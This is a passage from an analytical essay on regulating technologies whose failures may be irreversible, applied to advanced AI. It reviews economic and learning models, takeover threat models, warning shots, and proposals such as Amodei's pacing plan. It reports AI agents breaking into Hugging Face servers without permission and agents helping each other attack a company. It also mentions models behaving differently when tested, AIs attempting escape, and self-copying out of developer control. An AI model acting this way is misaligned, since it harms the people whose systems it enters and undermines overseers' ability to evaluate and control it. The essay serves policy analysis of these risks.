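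This is the most practical of the models, but its definition of the best outcome depends on the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will block good products and still count as a success. The model also assumes that harm to outsiders rises with the number of users, so that limiting users limits harm. That assumption fits a biased recruitment tool but not an AI agent, which can harm outsiders even during a small internal trial.

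Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then permits any product whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbids the rest. Because the future doesn't count, there is no reason to wait for information, so this version of the model has no option value. Under it, the regulator would approve the irreversible release worth 20 in the first example, although waiting was worth 50.

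### A cap on experimentation

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the regulator sees the test results, but Cruise's regulators did not at first learn that its car had dragged a pedestrian. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a developer that learns in private and a regulator that does not know what, if anything, the developer will discover, or how quickly. The paper looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

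They propose a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on research, and a hard limit on how far the developer can go. The limit could apply to the computing power used to train a model or to the number of people using a product. Below the limit, the developer can respond freely to what it learns. The developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, so if the developer wants to stop, the regulator would agree. At the limit, the developer must stop, however confident it has become.

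The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a developer will continue as long as the chance of disaster is below 30%, but society would want it to stop unless the chance is below 10%. If several years without incident lower the developer's estimate from 28% to 25% and then to 22%, it will carry on, even though society would want it to stop throughout. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research does not reliably prevent this, and in the worst case there is no limit to how badly society can do under it.

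Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural when harm is rare and extreme, as with an engineered pandemic or a market crash. There may be no small accidents to change the developer's mind before the large one. This is a serious objection to treating every year without an accident as a reason to expand.

The regulator can raise or lower the cap as it learns, but only in response to its own beliefs about safety, not the developer's. Such a cap could have stopped the 737 MAX fleet from growing after the first crash until the FAA had independent evidence that the danger had fallen.

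A cap designed for the worst case can do harm in ordinary cases, because it may stop a developer that has privately found good evidence of safety. A regulator with little expertise will also have little basis for adjusting the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat research itself as irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. The cap can therefore guard against a dangerous discovery only before it is made.

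### Rival countries and harm with no survivors

These models assume a single regulator or planner whose decisions apply to everyone relevant. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only one country and that countries need to cooperate when AI causes harm across borders.

Rivalry can reverse the advice. Suppose each of two countries would gain 2 by adopting a technology, but each adoption would cause an expected harm of 1.5 to each country. Whatever the other does, a country is better off by 0.5 if it adopts. But if both adopt, each gains 2 and loses 3, leaving it worse off by 1 than if neither had. A planner in charge of both countries would therefore wait, but a regulator in either one could understand this and still have reason to go ahead, unless the two countries could agree to wait and check that the other was doing so.

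The models also handle extinction poorly. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in the same units as output, so enough extra production can always make up for it. They note that this may not hold for existential risk, and cite the economist Charles Jones, who models an AI that speeds up growth but has a small probability of killing everyone. In his model, whether to use the AI depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and on whether the benefit they get from extra consumption has a limit. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people are risk-neutral, which leaves both factors out of their model.

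Their rule also calculates losses sector by sector, with no damage to sectors that have not adopted the technology. Extinction would end production in those sectors too and leave nobody to compensate. A two-stage rule could still help, but only if the first stage could reveal the danger without causing the disaster.

### Learning when a mistake is permanent

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they design programs that learn by acting. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes that a program can recover from any error. Under that assumption, the program can try every possible action, because later successes will make up for early failures. The assumption fails when a self-driving car causes a fatal crash, because no later success can make up for it.

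A choice called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A program that knows nothing in advance cannot tell which is which, and once it tries one, it cannot switch. No program can therefore guarantee a good result without some further assumption.

Many researchers avoid the problem by letting the program start again after a failure. Others judge it only by how well it does in the situation it has reached. By that standard, a program in Hell counts as performing optimally, because no action available there would improve its rewards.

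Plaut and colleagues instead give the program a mentor, such as a surgeon who supervises an AI surgeon. Before taking an action, the program checks whether the mentor has already shown it that action in a very similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor what to do and copies the answer. It also asks occasionally in familiar situations, to improve its general strategy. The method assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a very similar one.

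They prove that, over a long enough period, the program's average performance approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. It can therefore become almost self-sufficient without trying the disastrous actions itself. It may still fail where the mentor would, because the proof compares its performance with the mentor's and does not assume the mentor is perfect.

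The number of questions can still be very large. For a program that takes T steps, the upper limit grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Leaving aside constants, a program that takes a million steps might ask about 32,000 questions if one measurement is enough, but more than 500,000 if ten are needed. Real situations usually need many more than ten. Plaut and colleagues say the method is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the program some examples in advance could considerably reduce the number of questions.

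The program must also detect perfectly when a situation is unfamiliar, which nobody knows how to achieve. A mentor helps only if the program alerts them in time and they are paying attention. Neither was true when Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg.

A society introducing a new technology may have no mentor to ask. Surgeons can supervise an AI surgeon because they already know a good deal about what can go wrong in an operation. In 1923, nobody knew as much about how years of exposure to small amounts of lead from exhausts would affect children.

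## Whether catastrophic AI would allow a second attempt

Americans took about half a century to start removing lead from petrol, but when they did, plenty of people were alive and free to do it. Some writers argue that advanced AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody in that position. Their argument has four steps:

1. Correcting a technology takes survivors who can work out what went wrong and have the power to change it.
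2. A sufficiently capable AI system could kill those people or permanently take away their power.
3. Earlier, weaker systems may not reveal how the stronger one will fail.
4. If so, nobody can learn from the first decisive failure, and developers have to get that system right at the first attempt.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second and third are claims about what AI can do, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

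The argument does not include an estimate of how likely a decisive failure is, but even a small risk adds up if developers keep building new systems. Suppose each generation of AI has a 1% chance of failing decisively. The chance of getting through 50 generations without such a failure is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Repairs after an ordinary failure make later generations safer, but only research done before a decisive failure can lower the 1%.

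In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people are used to managing risks by trial and error, but that this cannot work for existential catastrophes, which must never happen even once. He defines these as events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, a collapse from which humanity cannot recover, or a permanent tyranny. He put the chance that AI would cause one within a century at about one in ten. This is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases to count.

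In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom thinks that if it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, many cities would have been lost whatever governments did.

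Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or something equally bad. Losses on that scale would leave several billion survivors, but they would have trouble making a second attempt because they would still have the dangerous knowledge. In the Szilard example, people who rebuilt civilisation could make the bomb again as soon as they had glass and electricity. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

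Van de Poel proposes compensation as a fallback when harm cannot be reversed, but it would not help people who were dead or had permanently lost the power to claim it. Because they could not make a developer pay, the threat of lawsuits also gives developers no incentive to prevent this kind of harm.

### Whether one failure could be decisive

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the second step. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology and are slow to trust it with dangerous tasks. They also distinguish capability from power, since a very capable system can control very little, and people decide how much control to give it. A system would have to do well at less important decisions, where its faults would show,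 before anyone let it make important ones.

They therefore favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A better email filter, for example, stops a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it. This approach is close to Wildavsky's case for trial and error, and its advantage is that nobody needs to predict which model will cause trouble.

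Slow adoption limits the damage from AI systems that people choose to rely on, but some harms do not depend on adoption. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into servers at Hugging Face and gained control of them, although Hugging Face had not decided to trust the agents with anything. A small group using AI to make a pathogen would also not have to wait for businesses to adopt the technology.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extrapolates from the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which he thinks might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

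People could repair even that disaster. Hugging Face, a fairly small company, stopped the real attack within days. The attack shows that agents can gain access without permission, but not that they could keep it against governments and companies determined to take it back. The second step requires a system that could keep access, and nobody has observed one. This is the weakest part of the argument, although nobody would have observed such a system before the first case anyway.

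Van de Poel raises a different worry, that dramatic scenarios draw attention away from more likely harms, as talk of self-copying nanorobots did with nanotechnology. The legal scholar Noam Kolt thinks the opposite bias is more common. He argues that lawmakers tend to overlook rare and extreme events, and that conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss whatever is hard to quantify. He wants cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to give more weight to the worst outcomes. Both biases seem real, and they probably affect different people.

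The comparison with nanorobots also has limits. Researchers could not study how a self-copying nanorobot might go wrong because nobody had built one, but they do have transcripts of AI agents helping each other attack a company. Many precautions against the worst case would also reduce ordinary harm. For example, a monitor that can pause an agent is useful whether the agent is about to delete a customer's files or do something far worse.

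But some precautions have no such side benefit. Bostrom thinks a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of everyone, in some cases already in place before anyone has invented the weapon. A government with that power might make itself impossible to remove, which would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Van de Poel's warning matters most here, because a precaution based on a mistaken forecast could itself be irreversible.

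### Whether weaker systems can teach enough

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on rejecting the third step, because it assumes that AI improves steadily enough for developers to learn from each system about the next. OpenAI also hopes to use existing models to make their successors safe. It has found that AI-written criticism helps people notice flaws in a model's work. It believes that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work), but says this is "not yet proven".

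Kolt doubts that progress is so even. He cites a model that failed completely at a set of logic and maths questions until longer training brought it close to perfect accuracy. He also points out that researchers find only the abilities they test for, so a system may be able to do more than anyone knows.

A safeguard may fail suddenly even if AI improves smoothly. Suppose a monitor stops every break-in by an agent whose skill is below 100. The first generation of agents has a skill of 70, and each new generation is 10% more skilled, so the next four reach about 77, 85, 93 and 102. The monitor stops the first four generations but not the fifth, although skill grew at the same rate throughout. Before that failure, anyone relying on the monitor's record would have seen only successes.

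A developer that measured the agents' skill, instead of counting failures, would have seen the margin shrinking. This is a good argument for the kind of testing that OpenAI and others already do. However, in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warns that agents may behave differently when they know they are being tested. If a model can tell a test from real use, the test may give a wrong measure of its skill.

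The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI's experience with earlier models did not prepare it for how persistent its long-running model would be, but limited use inside the company revealed the fault. Developers evidently learn something about future systems from present ones, but no one can safely test whether they learn enough about a system that could overpower everyone.

Developers also need time to use what they learn. If a flaw takes four months to understand and fix, the repair will be ready for the next generation when generations arrive every six months, but when they arrive every two months, two more will have appeared by then. This is one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

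### Warning incidents

People who believe catastrophic AI would allow no second attempt sometimes hope for a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that frightens governments into acting before an irreversible one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference covered by Computer Weekly that if AI caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, society would demand that governments shut the technology down, and trillions of dollars of investment would go to waste.

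Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that the first superintelligence would kill everyone, and its website includes an essay, *Will there be warning shots?*, on whether smaller disasters would help. They expect the early signs to be easy to dismiss, because an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence will try to escape in a small fraction of contrived tests, not destroy a tenth of the planet. They predict that people will say the AI was playing a role, and will be used to such reports by the time a later model tries harder.

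They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. An AI that causes a disaster and then loses must have been fairly weak, so the disaster will seem to be about something other than superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they should hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main precedent. Experts still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yet such research was continuing largely unhindered in August 2025. They think a large shock leads to a good response only if people in government have already prepared one.

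A successful second attempt also depends on finding out why the first one failed. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable source, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven crews that NASA later sent to land on the Moon did so. AI developers, by contrast, often retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what produced it, although OpenAI did identify a likely cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

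Warning signs now draw more of a response than they did in August 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that humanity had met the existing ones with "a collective shrug". The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, yet OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work afterwards. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to slow down. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

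Governments have been less receptive to slowing down. President Trump rejected the idea, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to release frontier models, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), and Anthropic released two in November. A warning incident can apparently change how companies train their models without changing their legal obligations.

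### Preparing for the incidents that people survive

If people respond well only to disasters they have prepared for, they can prepare for AI disasters now. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing failures and include little guidance on what everyone should do when prevention fails. He thinks even prevention that works 99% of the time will let some failures through.

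Other fields learned to coordinate through decades of practice. International rules now require governments to report certain disease outbreaks quickly, and nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents. Mengesha doubts that AI can follow the same path, because its failures may become more severe and leave less time to respond.

He proposes a public register of planned responses. An authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what evidence would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills. A company might also put up a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the evidence named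 in its plan appeared.

In the July attack, OpenAI took four days to link its own agents to the intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed. If every developer running hacking tests had agreed to check its agents whenever a victim reported an attack of unknown origin, OpenAI might have found the link in a few hours.

Knowing other people's plans may also make cooperation easier. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players can all contribute to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they are unsure where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers similarly do not know how capable a model can safely become or whether their rivals would stop there.

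Nobody has tried such a register for AI. It could cover only the scenarios that people thought of, and companies that wanted to keep their options open would have reason to file vague plans. It would also be useless after a decisive failure, and Mengesha accepts that preventing existential risks still matters most. The register would help people learn as much as possible from the incidents they survive. Near misses do the least harm of these, but people can learn from them only if somebody records and investigates them.

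### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that preventing small failures could even be harmful. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a fall that would break a few bones into one that kills her.

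Safety measures for AI might have the same effect. The argument assumes that AI will fail badly at some point, meaning that it will directly cause at least 10,000 deaths. It also assumes that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be, and that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. On these assumptions, if people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not adopt the safety measures.

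Cappelen and colleagues know how implausible this sounds, and present it as a puzzle, so that people who disagree have to say which assumption is wrong. The obvious one to question is that a bad failure is certain, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt it will, because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, random fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead, and a brief lapse would do more damage the more powerful AI had become.

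Whether a safety measure saves lives can depend on how people respond to the first failure. Suppose that without the measure, AI fails early and kills 10,000 people, and that with it, AI first fails later and kills 10 million. If the early failure makes people stop or fix the problem for good, going without the measure saves 9.99 million lives. In that case, the measure would be worth adopting only if it had more than a 99.9% chance of preventing the later failure. But if development continues after the early failure and the later one happens anyway, going without the measure leads to 10.01 million deaths instead of 10 million.

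The case against safety measures therefore depends on warning shots working, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but you should obviously save it. They reply that the later AI disasters are less certain than the terrorist's, and that an early one might make a later one less likely. That may be true, but anyone who would accept 10,000 deaths on that basis needs much better evidence for it.

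The comparison with chalk also fits some safety measures better than others. Training that makes a chatbot polite enough to sell may well help fund a more powerful one. A limit on the number of users, or a system that can cut off every agent within seconds, does much less to help a developer build more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues concede a similar point about handles fixed to the rock face. The handles help the climber go higher, but she can also grab them as she falls, so they might be a good idea overall.

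The argument is more convincing as a warning about hiding small failures. A developer that trains away a bad behaviour without finding its cause may get a model that seems safe enough to make more powerful. If the developer instead investigates and publishes what happened, it gets most of the benefit of an early disaster without anyone dying.

### What each policy assumes

Continuing to release and monitor models is the simplest policy, but it is safe only if the first serious failures are survivable and developers can learn enough from each system about the next. OpenAI's earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. Noticing the shift in time is difficult, because a record without disasters looks the same just before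 a decisive failure as it does when no such failure is possible.

Russell wants AI to follow the principle used in medicine, aviation and nuclear power, where the developer has to show that a product is safe enough before it is used. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to apply the same principle to training and testing, as OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases begin to do.

Someone can support this policy without thinking a decisive failure is likely, as long as they think it possible enough to justify putting the burden of proof on the developer. Critics dispute the policy's assumption that developers can produce convincing evidence before they expose anyone to the system. Westover doubts that OpenAI's safety cases can provide such evidence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Westover and Nathan Sheffield, both researchers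 at the AI Futures Project, make the same objection to Amodei's plan. If regulators enforced the standard and no developer could meet it, Russell's rule would amount to a ban until somebody found a way to do so.

Amodei's proposal to slow down assumes that developers can learn a great deal from present models, but that progress is too fast for them to use what they learn. He thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to be informative. Studying them to understand the risks of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the danger. If he is wrong about how much developers can learn from these models, the extra time will be much less useful.

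In September, Amodei proposed three steps: giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He turned these into a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Under the plan, the government could block training as well as release if a model passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he does not say where the thresholds should be.

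He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. Regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on its own models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Ninety days would have been more than enough time to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but far too little to repair the 737 MAX.

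Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic means them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have done none of what Amodei's essay describes. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without showing that companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out in time.

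The last option is prohibition. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity should not build superintelligence. A permanent ban makes sense if a decisive failure is a serious possibility and no amount of work on weaker systems could make the first superintelligence safe. If either assumption is wrong, a ban would give up enormous benefits for little in return. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

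A ban also has to cover everyone who could build the system. Amodei calls even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that covered everyone, including those states. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a ban is largely about whether governments can agree on one and enforce it; otherwise, it is about whether developers can make the first such system safe without learning from an earlier failure.
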